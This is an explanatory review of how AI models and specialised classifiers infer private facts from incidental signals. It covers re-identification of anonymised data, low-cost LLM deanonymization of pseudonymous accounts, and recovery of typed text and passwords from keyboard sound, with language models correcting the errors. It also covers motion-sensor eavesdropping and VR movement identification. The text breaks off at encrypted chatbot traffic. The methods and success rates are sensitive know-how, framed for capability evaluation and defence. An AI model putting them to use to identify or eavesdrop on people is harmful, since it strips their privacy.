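# Evaluating AI models for inferring private information from incidental signals

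## What counts as inferring a secret from an incidental signal?

People produce information as a by-product of doing other things. Typing makes a sound, a phone's motion sensor registers each step, a family's holiday photograph shows the street behind them, and every writer favors certain phrases. An observer can sometimes use these traces to work out something the person never meant to disclose. This used to take a purpose-built program or a skilled investigator, but general-purpose AI models now do some of it on request.

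A jog at sea is a plain example of inferring a secret from an incidental signal. On 13 March 2026, a young French naval officer ran about seven kilometres on deck and logged the run publicly on the fitness app Strava. The aircraft carrier Charles de Gaulle had been under orders since 3 March to sail for the Middle East, and according to Task & Purpose (2026), the post revealed where in the Mediterranean the ship was. The newspaper *Le Monde* made the connection without breaking into any system and confirmed it with a satellite photo, which put the carrier group roughly 100 kilometres off the Turkish coast, near Cyprus. According to The Maritime Executive's *Fitness app reveals location of French carrier strike group*, the officer may have been on an escort ship instead of the carrier, but the post would still have revealed the carrier's approximate location because the ships were sailing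 together.

### Signals, inferences and leaks

An *incidental signal* is data that someone produces as a by-product of doing something else. The running log is an example, because the officer wanted a record of exercise and the log also recorded the ship's position. The term *side channel* is narrower and means a physical or timing by-product of a device's operation that carries information about what the device is processing. The click of a key is a side channel because the sound depends on which key was pressed. The shopfront in the background of a photograph is an incidental signal but not a side channel, because it is unrelated to how the camera works.

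Observers can draw several kinds of conclusions from such signals. *Attribute inference* means working out a personal fact that someone did not state, such as their home city or income. *Re-identification*, or deanonymization, means identifying the real person behind an anonymous or pseudonymous record, text or account. *Account linking* means establishing that two accounts belong to the same person, whether or not anyone learns that person's name.

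In practice, attribute inference and re-identification overlap. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) describes deanonymization as building a profile of the anonymous person from their posts, then matching the profile to a known identity. Attribute inference is thus often the first step in re-identification. It can also do harm without re-identification, for instance when a shop that already knows a customer's name infers a pregnancy or an illness.

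Inference differs from a leak, in which the secret itself gets out, as when a thief copies a hospital's database or a clerk emails a file to the wrong address. It also differs from *memorisation*, though the two are harder to tell apart in a language model. Suppose a user pastes in an unsigned essay and the model names the author. The model may have inferred the name from the essay's content and style, or it may have seen the essay with its byline in the training data and repeated a published fact. The answer is the same either way, but the remedies differ. Removing the essay from the training data would stop the repetition, but it wouldn't stop a model from inferring who wrote a new text.

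### Counting identifying bits

Most details in an ordinary post fit thousands of people, but several together may fit only one, because each detail narrows the pool of possible people. If a fraction *p* of people have some trait, learning that a target has it gives −log₂ *p* bits of information, where one bit halves the pool. Rarer traits therefore give more information. *Quantifying the information content of personal data* (Cook, 2017) gives sex as the simplest case, at 1 bit. If 75% of people can roll their tongues, learning that someone can do it gives only 0.415 bits, while learning that they can't gives 2 bits.

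Roughly 33 bits of information are enough to distinguish everyone on Earth, since 2 to the 33rd power is about 8.6 billion. A trait shared by 1 person in 1,000 supplies about 10 bits. Three independent traits of that kind supply about 30 bits, enough to narrow 8 billion people to about 8. Ordinary signals can supply as much information as one of these traits. For example, a web browser sends each site a line of text stating its version and operating system. In an early measurement, the digital-rights group EFF found that this line alone carried about 10.5 bits on average, so only about 1 in 1,500 other users shared it.

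The word "independent" is doing a lot of work there, and real clues rarely earn it. When two traits go together, the information in both is

bits(A and B) = −log₂ P(A) − log₂ P(B given A),

so B counts only at its rarity among people who already have A. An example from Sweeney (2000), in *Simple Demographics Often Identify People Uniquely*, shows how this can go either way. In the 1990 census, one Chicago postcode consisted mostly of a retirement community, with fewer than 12 residents under 65. Learning that a resident is 70 adds almost nothing to the postcode. Learning that a resident is 35 nearly finishes the search, although 35 is a perfectly common age in the country at large. Averaged over a whole population, though, overlap between traits can only reduce the total, so adding up bits as if the traits were independent gives too high a figure.

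Postcode, sex and birth date do not quite identify every American, although a naive sum of their information suggests they should. In *Bits of information in age, birthday, and birthdate*, Cook calculates that sum as 29.7 bits, and fewer than 29 would be enough to tell all Americans apart.

### Three founding measurements

Sweeney, a computer scientist, estimated how many people those three facts single out. The census does not publish individual birth dates, so Sweeney used 1990 summary tables of the number of residents in each age band and postcode to estimate how many people were likely to be the only one with their combination. The result was 216 million of 248 million, or 87% of the US population. Using the town instead of the postcode lowered the share to 53%, and using the county lowered it to 18%. Golle repeated the exercise on the 2000 census in *Revisiting the Uniqueness of Simple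 Demographics in the US Population* and got 63%, which is still a majority. Papers, including one by Lermen and colleagues, continue to quote the 87%, but it is better treated as the high end.

To name a person whose combination of facts is unique, the searcher needs a second list that has the same facts next to a name. Sweeney bought such a list, the voter register of Cambridge, Massachusetts, for twenty dollars. It held 54,805 voters, far fewer than the roughly 365,000 possible combinations of sex, postcode and birth date. Hospital records released without names included the same three fields. AboutMyInfo's *How unique am I?*, a page from Sweeney's project, reports that this kind of matching identified the medical information of William Weld, a former governor of the state.

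Movement is closer to an incidental signal than the birth date and postcode people knowingly write on forms, because a phone leaves a trail of the antennas it connects to whether or not its owner thinks about it. *The risk of re-identification remains high even in country-scale location datasets* (Farzanehfar, Houssiau and de Montjoye, 2021) reports a 2013 finding by Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye and colleagues that four points, each a place and a time, were enough to single out 95% of people in a dataset of 1.5 million. The measure is *unicity*, the fraction of people whose trail is the only one in the data containing a few points drawn from it at random. *Unique in the shopping mall*, by de Montjoye, Radaelli and colleagues, found that four points singled out 90% of 1.1 million people in three months of credit card records, and that knowing the price of a purchase raised the risk further.

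The 95% figure does not apply everywhere. *Re-Identification Risk versus Data Utility for Aggregated Mobility Research* puts it at nearly 75% for phone users in Shenzhen with four points, and adding more points barely raised it, with a ceiling near 80%. Only 37% of the city's mobile users called frequently, compared with 80% in the United States, and people who use their phones less leave less location data.

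A more serious objection was that datasets of a million people are small. The privacy researcher Khaled El Emam estimated that four points would single out only about 1% of people in a dataset of some 20 million. Farzanehfar and colleagues tested this with three months of location records for a million people, and four points still singled out 98% of them. They also tested El Emam's method by using data on 200,000 people to predict how many would be unique among a million, given two points. The method predicted 30%, but the measured figure was about 70%. They prove that the method always gives the lowest risk the data allow, because it assumes that everyone is either unique or has exactly one double.

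Their model estimates a unicity of 93% for 60 million people and four points. Because this is an extrapolation, they added a lower bound that does not depend on the model. Unicity falls more and more slowly as a dataset grows, so a straight line extended at the last measured slope must stay below the true curve. The line gives at least 22% with four points and at least 87% with five. The 22% is far below the model's 93%, but still well above the 5% that the United Nations' Centre for Humanitarian Data adopted as an acceptable risk.

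Film ratings can identify people much as places can. In October 2006 Netflix, then a DVD rental service, published about 100 million ratings by 480,189 subscribers, without names, for a contest to improve its recommendations. In *Robust De-anonymization of Large Datasets*, Narayanan and Shmatikov (2008) asked how much an outsider needed to know about a subscriber to find their record. Eight ratings with their dates singled out 99% of records, even if two of the ratings were wrong and the dates were off by up to two weeks. Two ratings, with dates accurate to within three days, were enough for 68%. For the other 32%, the outsider lacked only about 3 of the 19 bits of information needed to pick out one record from the whole dataset.

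This result was new because the matching tolerated errors, whereas Sweeney's needs the right birth date. Film histories can be matched despite mistakes because they are *sparse*. Each person has rated a tiny fraction of the catalogue, usually including some obscure titles as well as hits, and most subscribers had nobody in the data who closely resembled them. The correlation problem from the previous section applies here too. People who watch one cult film tend to watch others, so Narayanan and Shmatikov warn against multiplying the information in one film by the number of films.

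Narayanan and Shmatikov then tried the matching on real people, using public ratings on the Internet Movie Database (IMDb). The site's terms restricted automated collection, so they sampled only a few dozen users, and they found matches for two. The matches scored 28 and 15 standard deviations above the runners-up, but no one could confirm them. After this re-identification, they moved to attribute inference, using one of the two users' full Netflix history to infer political leanings and make strong guesses about religious views, neither of which the user's public ratings showed.

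So the famous percentages measure uniqueness, and the evidence for linking records to public profiles comes from two people. Farzanehfar and colleagues overlook this distinction when they credit the Netflix study with showing that close to 90% of people in the dataset could be re-identified.

### How accuracy changes with the size of the crowd

Each of these numbers applies to a particular *candidate pool*, the set of people or accounts among which the searcher looks for a match. Picking one face out of five is easier than picking one out of a million, but how fast accuracy drops as the pool grows depends on the signal. *A scaling law to model the effectiveness of identification techniques* (Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye, 2025) presents a way to forecast this drop from small experiments.

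One model of identification sorts the pool into groups whose members look identical on the available clues. Someone in a group of four has one chance in four of being matched correctly. The average of these chances over all *n* people is the *correctness*, κ = (1/*n*) Σ 1/|S(*x*)|, where |S(*x*)| is the size of person *x*'s group. The model predicts κ for any pool size from two quantities: the entropy, or average number of bits the clues supply, and the "tail complexity", or how far the population spreads out into rare combinations of clues. On this model, a technique that is right 99% of the time among 100 people and 80% among 1,000 should be right about 21% of the time among 10,000.

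This also corrects the 33-bit rule, which wrongly assumes that every combination of traits is equally common. With clues worth 40 bits on average, more than the 33 required, the model's correctness for the whole world population ranges from 99% down to 45% depending on the tail. People with many rare traits are easy to find, while people with common traits are hard to tell apart. Counting bits helps explain why identification is possible, but it poorly predicts how often identification will succeed.

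Signals differ in how well they identify people as the pool of candidates grows. *Stylometry*, the measurement of writing style, did well in a test with 500 authors, but its predicted accuracy drops quickly once the pool passes 100 to 1,000 people. Rocher and colleagues conclude that identifying a comment's author in a small forum is a real risk, while doing so among a whole country's internet users might work only for a few people with unusual styles or topics. A face recognition system that was about as accurate as stylometry among 100 people barely lost accuracy as the pool grew. The researchers project that, from one photograph, it would correctly identify 62% of all 7.53 billion people.

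The 62% figure needs caution because it extrapolates about 7,500-fold from a test on one million faces. For machine-learned techniques such as these, the forecasting model's typical error was 10 percentage points for a pool ten times larger than the sample, and 23 points for a pool a thousand times larger. The contrast between faces and prose is probably reliable, but the exact 62% is much less so. Each curve also describes only one technique. The stylometry curve describes a deep-learning system built for the purpose, and a model that also considers what a text is about would need its own curve.

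### Classifiers, general-purpose models and practical obscurity

That stylometry system is a *specialised classifier*, a model trained for one inference task on labelled examples of one kind of signal. Somebody has to collect the examples, train the model and know how to run it, and the model can then do only that task. The Netflix matching involved no training but was just as narrow. It took in a table of ratings and dates, and could not have used a blog post that mentioned the films in passing.

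A *general-purpose model*, such as a large language model that also reads images, does many tasks without separate training for each. It can take the blog post as it stands. A good specialised classifier may well remain more accurate on a single signal, but a general-purpose model accepts whatever the person happened to leave behind, and its user needs no expertise. The most capable general-purpose models at a given time are called *frontier models*. *Open-weight models* are those whose parameters anyone can download and run without the developer's controls, so refusals built into the developer's own service may not apply to them.

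For most people, anonymity has rested on *practical obscurity*, the protection that public but scattered information has because collecting and connecting it takes too much work. Sweeney's results and those of Narayanan and Shmatikov were known for years, but throwaway accounts and anonymous forums went on largely undisturbed. According to Lermen and colleagues, this was because the attacks needed either neatly structured data or many hours from a skilled investigator, which only a high-value target would justify. In their own tests, frontier models matched pseudonymous profiles to real people for $1 to $4 each. They note that the models use the same clues a good investigator would, but the low price suggests that practical obscurity is disappearing.

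### Precision, recall and the purpose of an evaluation

Judging such a system requires both its *precision*, the share of its guesses that are correct, and its *recall*, the share of findable targets that it finds. Schneier (2013), in *Reidentifying Anonymous Data*, reports a later test by Sweeney that shows both. Of 1,130 volunteers in the Personal Genome Project, a public collection of DNA data, about 579 had given their postcode, birth date and sex. Sweeney's team named 241 of them using voter rolls and other public records, and the project confirmed 97% of the names. Precision was therefore 97%, if one accepts nicknames and variant first names (AboutMyInfo gives a range of 84% to 97%). The team correctly named about 234 of the 579, or 40%. True recall was presumably higher, since some volunteers would not have been in any public list and so could not have been found there.

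There is a tradeoff between precision and recall. A system that may abstain can answer only when it is nearly sure, which raises precision but lowers recall. Narayanan and Shmatikov chose this approach because they could not check their matches. Precision also falls when the *base rate*, the share of queries that have any true match in the pool, is low. Neither precision nor recall alone determines how dangerous a system is. Rocher and colleagues point out that a technique that is right only 5% of the time still exposes some people, and one that is right 99% of the time still misidentifies 1%, possibly the same group repeatedly. A stalker who can check guesses by other means might accept poor precision, which would harm the strangers the system names by mistake.

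A *dangerous-capability evaluation* tests whether a model can do something that would enable serious harm, in order to inform decisions about whether to release the model, to whom, and with what safeguards. High accuracy is therefore not enough to make a result alarming. The evaluator also has to estimate *uplift*, which is how much more a person can do with the model than with other available tools. A model that matches a voter register to a hospital file on three shared columns gives almost no uplift, because any database program has been able to do that since the 1990s. Uplift may be large if the model can identify someone from ten years of their forum posts, even if a patient investigator could have done the same in a week.

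## What can be recovered from the sound of typing?

For more than twenty years, recovering text from the sound of typing has required a specialised classifier. Researchers have recently begun using language models to correct the classifier's mistakes, which makes ordinary prose much easier to recover but barely helps with random passwords.

### Why keys sound different

Shmatikov's lecture slides, *0x1A Great Papers in Computer Security*, give two reasons why keys on a keyboard sound different from one another. The keys share a supporting plate, which makes a different sound depending on where it is struck, and each key is built slightly differently from its neighbours.

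To guess keys from a recording, software isolates each keystroke and measures how loud it is at different frequencies. A classifier trained on labelled keystrokes then assigns a probability to every key, and the most probable key is its guess. Neighbouring keys sound alike, so wrong guesses are often keys next to the right one.

The microphone also picks up the laptop and the room. Maurya (2026), in *Domain-Invariant and Language-Model-Assisted Acoustic Side-Channel Attacks on Keyboards*, a master's thesis from Delhi, writes the recording as

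x = h ∗ s,

where s is the sound that identifies the key, h is the colouring that the laptop, room and microphone add, and ∗ (convolution) applies that colouring to the sound. The classifier receives only x. If all its training examples come from one laptop, h never changes, and the classifier may learn to recognise keys only through that particular h. This is a large part of why laboratory accuracy drops elsewhere.

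### The first attacks

In *Keyboard Acoustic Emanations* (2004), Asonov and Agrawal trained a neural network to tell keys apart by sound on computer keyboards, telephones and cash machines. When they cut pieces out of a keyboard's plate, the network could no longer distinguish two keys, which supports the idea that the plate helps make keys sound different. Flower notes, in a student presentation with the same title, that Asonov and Agrawal distinguished two keys from 15 metres but ran every other test from half a metre.

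Their attack needed a recording of the victim typing a known text on the same keyboard, which an eavesdropper would rarely have. Li Zhuang, Feng Zhou and Doug Tygar removed that requirement a year later in *Keyboard Acoustic Emanations Revisited*. According to Princeton CITP's *Acoustic Snooping on Typed Information*, they needed only about fifteen minutes of audio of someone typing, mostly in English. Their software grouped keystrokes that sounded alike and used patterns in English to work out which letter each group stood for, much as a person solves a cryptogram.

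### What the 95% figure measures

*A Practical Deep Learning-Based Acoustic Side Channel Attack on Keyboards* (Harrison, Toreini and Mehrnezhad, 2023) reports the best-known modern result. Its classifier identified 95% of keystrokes recorded by a phone next to a laptop and 93% of those recorded over a Zoom call.

The experiment used one MacBook Pro. For each recording method, the researchers pressed 36 keys (the letters and digits) 25 times each, which gave 900 keystrokes, and held back 180 for the test. Each recording contained a single key pressed 25 times in a row, so the data included no typed text. The training and test keystrokes came from the same recordings, and so from the same keyboard in the same position. The paper reports no test on a second typist. The phone lay 17 centimetres from the laptop, on a folded cloth that damped vibrations from the desk.

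An accuracy of 95% on 180 keystrokes means nine errors. With so small a test, the true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 91% to 97%, and the difference between the phone and Zoom results is only three or four keystrokes.

The Zoom result also needs more caution than the phone result. The typist was alone in the meeting and recorded it on the same computer, so the sound never travelled to another listener. The software that located the keystrokes adjusted itself until it found the correct number of them, which a real eavesdropper wouldn't know. The training was also fragile. During development, accuracy on the Zoom data never passed 52% when the researchers divided each key's presses evenly between training and testing, but it reached 96% with a random division. *Improving Acoustic Side-Channel Attacks on Keyboards Using Transformers and Large Language Models* (Park, Ayati and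 Cai, 2025) later averaged 96.7% on the same recordings with an even division, so the recordings did contain enough information to identify most keystrokes.

An earlier attack that Harrison and colleagues review is a better guide to performance in unfamiliar settings. It scored 72.25% on unknown typists and keyboards, compared with 91.2% in cross-validation, where training and test data come from the same collection.

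### From keystrokes to passwords

A password is useful only if every character is right. If errors are independent, a classifier with 95% accuracy per key recovers a random 12-character password with probability

0.95¹² ≈ 0.54.

At the headline accuracy, the attacker gets the whole password on the first try a little over half the time. At 93% accuracy the chance is 42%, and at 72.25% it is 2%.

Errors are probably not independent, because some recordings are cleaner than others. At the same average accuracy, the model would then recover more than 54% of passwords without errors and make several errors in each of the rest.

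The sound of typing can reveal a lot about a password even when the first guess is wrong. A random 12-character password made of lower-case letters and digits carries about 62 bits of information. If the sound narrowed every character to five possible keys, only about 28 bits would remain, or 244 million possible passwords. A computer could search that many if it could check its guesses, but a login page that locks after ten attempts would stop it.

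Errors in the classifier's output are much easier to correct in ordinary prose than in a random password. If the output is "Hwllo", an English reader can tell that the "w" should be an "e", because few strings of letters are words and few strings of words are sentences. In a random password every string is equally likely, so there is no reason to prefer the "e". Maurya measured this difference on audio from video calls. Correction by a language model reduced the error rate on ordinary text to 8.1% of characters. On random strings the rate stayed near 28%, only slightly below the 31% without the model.

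Passwords that people make up fall in between, because they contain words and familiar substitutions. In Maurya's tests, language models raised the share of these passwords recovered in full by 8 to 12 percentage points, compared with at most 2 to 3 points for random passwords.

### Language models as proofreaders

Park and colleagues used Harrison's recordings to test how much this repair can correct. They first improved the classifier, reporting gains of 5.0 points on the phone recordings and 5.9 on Zoom, but those figures compare their best training run with Harrison's result. Their average over five runs was about 96.5% on both, a much smaller improvement.

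The researchers then spelled out 1,000 English sentences with the recorded keystrokes and added artificial noise until the classifier got roughly 95%, 85% or 70% of the characters right. GPT-4o, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, corrected the typos. The researchers scored the output with BLEU, which measures how many short runs of words match the true text and gives a perfect match a score of 1. On one of the two sets of recordings, the correction raised the score from 0.09 to 0.94 when about 85% of characters were right, and from 0.02 to 0.64 when about 70% were. The scores before correction are so low because the errors are spread across words. When 85% of characters are right, a five-letter word comes out intact only 44% of the time.

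In a follow-up, *Making Acoustic Side-Channel Attacks on Noisy Keyboards Viable*, Ayati, Park and colleagues (2025) report that classification accuracy fell by more than 50% under heavy noise. They also trained Llama-3.2-3B, a small open-weight model, to correct the errors, and it reached 98–99% of GPT-4o's accuracy with about one sixty-seventh of the parameters. The correction step therefore doesn't require a frontier model or a provider's permission.

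These results are better evidence about correcting typos than about eavesdropping in a noisy café. Park and colleagues assembled the sentences from isolated presses on one keyboard, without the overlapping sounds of fast typing, and used computer-generated noise. The recordings didn't include the space bar, so they assumed the classifier would recognise spaces as reliably as letters.

In these experiments, a specialised classifier processes the audio, and the general-purpose model receives only the resulting garbled text. The skill of reconstructing the original from garbled text can also help recover text from encrypted network traffic. Building the classifier is a separate ability to test in general-purpose models.

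### Unfamiliar keyboards, typists and rooms

Harrison's recordings can't be used to test how well a classifier works on a new keyboard. *DECKER* (Maurya, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) introduced a dataset for that purpose, with 53 people typing on 37 laptop keyboards in places from quiet libraries to cafés. Four ordinary classifiers that scored 88–95% on keyboards from their training data scored 37 to 41 percentage points lower on new ones.

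The researchers' system, DECKER, filters out some of the laptop's effect on the sound and penalises the classifier for relying on what remains. The table shows the percentage of keystrokes that DECKER and the best of the four ordinary classifiers identified correctly.

| What was new in the test | Ordinary classifier: familiar → new | DECKER: familiar → new |
|---|---|---|
| Keyboard | 95.3 → 58.1 | 98.9 → 81.3 |
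| Typist | 94.8 → 60.4 | 98.4 → 82.7 |
| Surroundings | 93.9 → 55.1 | 98.1 → 78.9 |

DECKER more than halves the accuracy lost on new keyboards. But the drop from 98.9% to 81.3% accuracy per key still cuts the chance of recovering all of a random 12-character password from 88% to 8%. With the ordinary classifier, the chance on a new keyboard is about 1 in 700.

Maurya also tested whether the system ignores which keyboard is used. Without the filtering step, a simple program correctly identified the keyboard from the classifier's internal data 94.2% of the time. With the filter, this fell to 21.7%, still far above the roughly 3% expected from guessing among 37 keyboards.

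Keystrokes were harder to identify from call audio. The best of the speech models that Maurya adapted to classify single keystrokes identified only 51% of them on calls with unfamiliar keyboards. This is far below Harrison's 93%, and probably a better guide to what a stranger on a call could do with this kind of classifier.

The thesis's figures for whole sentences are harder to accept. It reports that DECKER recovered 42.6% of sentences without a single error before any language model was applied, with 81.3% accuracy per key. If errors were independent, that accuracy would produce a 42.6% error-free rate only for strings of about four characters. Either the errors are heavily clustered or the measure is looser than its definition, so the figures for single keystrokes are safer to use. Everyone also typed the same standard paragraph, so it is unclear how well the system handles other text.

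### Recovering prose with no labelled recordings

DECKER needs a large collection of labelled keystrokes from other people, but not the victim's keyboard. *Transforming Keystroke Noise to Text* (Okada, Ito and colleagues, 2026) uses no labelled recordings. It combines the 2005 idea of grouping similar sounds with modern language models, which compare several possible letters for each group before choosing one.

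The test used four laptops and three business-style emails, with a phone beside the laptop. After 150 keystrokes, the reconstruction scored 0.941 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match, which means about nine corrections in 150 characters. Two older methods scored 0.397 and 0.311 on the same recordings, even with the same language-model proofreading at the end. So most of the improvement came from using knowledge of language earlier, while the letters were still uncertain.

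At the typing speed in the study, 150 keystrokes take about a minute, compared with the fifteen minutes of typing used in 2005. Length still matters a great deal, since the score was only 0.442 after 100 keystrokes. This suggests that the method threatens the privacy of a typed paragraph, though a one-line reply is fairly safe.

Okada and colleagues also recorded vibrations through three metres of desk and through a wall, as well as sound that reached another participant in an online meeting. Scores generally reached about 0.9 after 150 to 250 keystrokes. The meeting recording is better evidence for attacks over calls than Harrison's solo Zoom recording, but the rooms were quiet and the researchers had switched off the meeting software's noise suppression. A person also checked the detected keystrokes and picked out one press of the space bar by ear.

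The method relies on English, so it doesn't work on random passwords. But it can handle some complications of real typing, such as use of the shift key. Harrison and colleagues wrote in 2023 that no study they surveyed could pick out the release of the shift key among other keystrokes, so an attacker couldn't be sure which letters were capitals. Okada's system found all 12 presses and all 12 releases of the shift key in one recording of English text.

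### Masking noise and other defences

*SoK* (2023), a review of acoustic side channels, reports that quieter keyboards don't work well as a defense. The keystrokes still stand out from the background unless the manufacturer mounts each key on its own plate. The review also lists proposed defenses that nobody had evaluated, such as injecting fake taps.

Masking noise has been tested more, and its effect depends on the kind of noise. Okada and colleagues played sound through a loudspeaker while recording one text being typed on one laptop. At 60 decibels, a babble of voices cut the score for the three-metre desk recording to 0.365 after 200 keystrokes, while random noise at the same volume left it at 0.975. Babble was less dependable on a call, where the score was 0.230 after 200 keystrokes but rose to 0.970 after 300. The attack failed on recordings made through the wall when either sound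 was played at 50 decibels.

Harrison and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which mixing fake keystrokes into the call protected the typist better than mixing in white noise, which software is good at removing. They suggest adding the keystrokes only while someone is typing, since constant clatter would annoy the other people on the call.

Another approach is to distort the sound of each keystroke slightly before sending it. *Don't Skype & Type! Acoustic Eavesdropping in Voice-Over-IP* (2016) tested this with recordings from one laptop model. With the distortion, one way of analysing the sound did no better than random guessing, but another lost only half its accuracy. How well a defence appears to work therefore depends on the analysis it is tested against. Maurya expects defences that change only a keyboard's characteristic sound to fail against systems like DECKER, which learn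 to ignore it, but did not test any defences in the thesis.

Noise suppression in meeting software may be the most practical protection, because it already exists and spares listeners the sound of typing. Okada and colleagues recommend turning it on by default, but they didn't measure how much it would reduce their scores. Harrison's Zoom recordings still produced the 93% result with noise suppression at its lowest setting.

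Typists can also protect themselves. In one older study that Harrison and colleagues cite, keystroke recognition fell from 64% to 40% when people touch-typed. Long random passwords contain no patterns that a language model could use to correct misheard letters, and a second login step limits the damage if someone overhears a password. These two password measures don't protect an email, which an eavesdropper can understand even with several letters wrong.

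## What do motion sensors and encrypted traffic reveal?

Typing shakes the desk, and a phone lying nearby can register the vibrations with its motion sensors. Encryption hides the words of a chatbot's reply but not the size and timing of the pieces it arrives in. Specialised classifiers can infer a good deal from both signals. General-purpose models given the raw numbers have mostly done badly, though there are few tests and they used models that are now getting old.

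### How motion sensors pick up taps, steps and speech

A phone's accelerometer measures changes in its speed along three directions, and its gyroscope measures how fast it turns. Tapping near a corner of the screen tips the phone slightly towards that corner, so the readings depend on where the finger landed. Walking produces a rhythm that varies with a person's build and gait. People can recognise such rhythms by eye. *Unique Identification of 50,000+ Virtual Reality Users* (Nair, Guo and colleagues, 2023) describes a 1977 experiment in which six participants recognised their friends 38% of the time from the movement of eight points on the body.

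It is less obvious why a gyroscope should respond to speech. Michalevsky, Boneh and Nakibly explain the mechanism in *Gyrophone* (2014). The chip contains a tiny mass that vibrates constantly. When the phone turns, a sideways force acts on the mass,

F = 2m v × ω,

where m is the mass, v its velocity and ω the rate of turning. The chip measures the sideways movement to work out ω. Sound can push the same mass sideways, and the push then appears in the readings as a small rotation.

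Phones in 2014 let apps read the gyroscope at most 200 times a second, which directly captures tones only up to 100 Hz. The fundamental tones of human voices run from roughly 80 to 1,100 Hz. Higher tones still affect the readings, because at this sampling rate a tone at f Hz looks the same as one at |f − 200N| Hz, where N is any whole number. A 280 Hz tone, for example, shows up at 80 Hz. A classifier can learn patterns in the resulting signal even though a listener can't understand it.

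### Taps on a screen and movements of the wrist

*Two Novel Defenses against Motion-Based Keystroke Inference Attacks* (2014) explains that programs that infer keystrokes from motion sensors first find when each tap starts and ends, then guess the key from the readings in between. *Deep-Spying* (2015), a thesis on smartwatches, reviews the early results on phones. Owusu and colleagues recovered 59 of 99 six-character passwords from the accelerometer alone. Another group identified individual letters with up to 90% accuracy. At 90%, a program would get all six letters of a password right about 53% of the time if errors were independent.

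Results like these can overstate how well a real attack would work. *Two Novel Defenses* used the exact start and end time of every tap in its evaluation, so it measured only the guessing step. A spying app would also have to find the taps, perhaps while the phone was on a moving bus.

A smartwatch moves with the hand that types. According to *A Survey on Sensor-based Threats to Internet-of-Things (IoT) Devices and Applications* (2018), its motion readings can reveal keystrokes because the keys on a standard layout are fixed distances apart, so the hand moves differently between each pair of keys. Two-handed typing should be harder to follow because the watch is on only one wrist.

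Researchers have also used phone motion sensors to infer things unrelated to typing. *Kinetic Song Comprehension* (2019) lists studies that tracked a metro passenger's route and worked out what a nearby 3D printer was making.

### Speech from a gyroscope

Michalevsky and colleagues tested their idea with 220 recordings of ten people saying the digits. They played these through loudspeakers, including a subwoofer, at about the volume of a loud conversation. With a Nexus 4 phone, their best classifier identified which person was speaking 50% of the time, against 10% for guessing. It recognised the spoken digit only 17% of the time, against 9% for guessing. Training and testing on one person's voice raised digit recognition to 65%, though that test had just 44 recordings, and combining the readings of two devices raised it to 77%.

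Accuracy depended heavily on the phone. On a Samsung Galaxy S III, the best method identified 20% of speakers, and digit recognition was close to chance.

Michalevsky and colleagues suggest that an app could overhear credit card numbers this way. But at 65% accuracy per digit, and assuming independent errors, the app would get all 16 digits right about once in 1,000 attempts, and only after training on the victim's voice.

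Later researchers doubted that ordinary conversation reaches the sensors. *AccEar* (2022) notes that the *Gyrophone* experiment had the phone and the loudspeaker on the same solid surface, which carried the vibrations. It also cites a study that found speech traveling through air is too weak to affect the sensors.

Researchers then turned to sound from the phone itself. In *Motion Sensor-based Privacy Attack on Smartphones* (2019), the accelerometer picked up the phone's own loudspeaker through the body of the phone, so the table no longer mattered. *EarSpy* (Mahdad, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) extended this to the small speaker that people hold to the ear. Manufacturers have been fitting more powerful versions of this speaker, which researchers had thought too quiet. These results make the voice at the other end of a call a more plausible target than conversation in the room.

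### Identifying people in virtual reality

The virtual-reality (VR) study by Nair and colleagues is much larger than any of these. A VR headset and its two hand controllers record their position and orientation dozens of times a second. The researchers obtained about 2.7 million recordings of 55,541 people playing Beat Saber, a game in which players slice oncoming blocks in time to music. The players had installed an add-on that uploads their recordings to a public leaderboard.

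After training on five minutes of movement per person, the system identified the right player from the whole pool 94.33% of the time using 100 seconds of new movement. Accuracy fell to 73.20% with ten seconds and 48% with two. The researchers tested it on separate playing sessions, nearly always from different days, so it could not succeed by recognising where a player stood during a particular session.

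Telling 55,541 people apart takes almost 16 bits of information. Fixed physical measurements, such as height and reach, supplied about 12 bits, enough to distinguish some 4,000 people. The rest had to come from how people moved. This helps explain why models in earlier laboratory studies, none with more than 511 participants, could do well without learning much about movement. Practice also made people easier to identify. Accuracy exceeded 99.5% for players with at least 100 recordings, probably because their movements had become habitual.

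The 94% applies to one game in which everyone performs similar movements, and Nair and colleagues say it may not carry over to other applications. Every player in the test was also in the training data (a base rate of 100%), so the system never had to recognise that a player was new. It matches a session to an existing account, which amounts to account linking.

The system was a specialised classifier built from decision trees. The deep-learning methods that the researchers tried did worse.

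### Can general-purpose models read raw sensor data?

A few groups have given sensor readings directly to language models, with conflicting results. *SensorLM* (2025) compared general language models with one trained to connect wearable-sensor data to text. The general models performed close to chance at identifying which of 20 activities a recording showed, while the purpose-trained model did well. But according to *Adaptive and Robust Data Poisoning Detection and Sanitization in Wearable IoT Systems* (2025), a study called HARGPT found that language models beat trained classifiers at recognising activities such as walking, cycling and climbing stairs from raw readings.

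Memorisation might account for some of this, because researchers in this field often reuse public datasets that may have ended up in the models' training data. *More Features Are Not More Evidence* (2026), a paper on the limits of recognising activities without training, cites another titled *Large Language Models Memorize Sensor Datasets!* A model trained on a dataset and its labels could score well on it and still fail on data from a new person's phone.

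For now, specialised classifiers seem to work better on raw motion data, but the evidence is thin. These comparisons tested recognition of everyday activities, which is probably much easier than inferring a passcode or identifying one player among thousands. The models in the *SensorLM* comparison are also at least a year and a half old, so the result may not hold for current frontier models.

### Sampling limits, permissions and local processing

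One defence against recovering speech from motion sensors is to limit how often apps can read them. Michalevsky and colleagues found that in 2014 Android phones allowed apps 200 readings a second and iPhones allowed 100. Most browsers limited web pages to 20 or 25, but Firefox on Android allowed 200. The researchers argue that a lower limit for apps would be effective without breaking existing ones. A lower limit would do less to hide taps or gait, since a phone's own movements are mostly slower than 20 cycles a second.

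Phones could also ask permission before an app reads the sensors, which neither Android nor iOS did in 2014. But permission helps only if people understand what they are granting. *GAIROSCOPE* (2022) points out that users think of gyroscopes as safe and may approve access without suspicion, and that the phone may show no sign that an app is reading the gyroscope. A web page can read it too, so a spy may not need to install an app.

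Another approach is to keep the readings on the phone and send only a conclusion. *A-GE* (2026) describes an age check that uses six seconds of phone motion and discloses only whether the person meets an age requirement. The raw readings are worth protecting because, in the paper's tests, a classifier told women from men with 72.6% accuracy, although estimates of exact age had large errors.

Local processing is harder to apply to multiplayer virtual reality because the other players' headsets need each player's movement data to animate that player's avatar. The game sends this data to them through a server, and the server's operator or any of the other players could use it to try to identify the player.

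### Why encrypted chatbot traffic leaks

Encryption scrambles a message but leaves its length almost unchanged:

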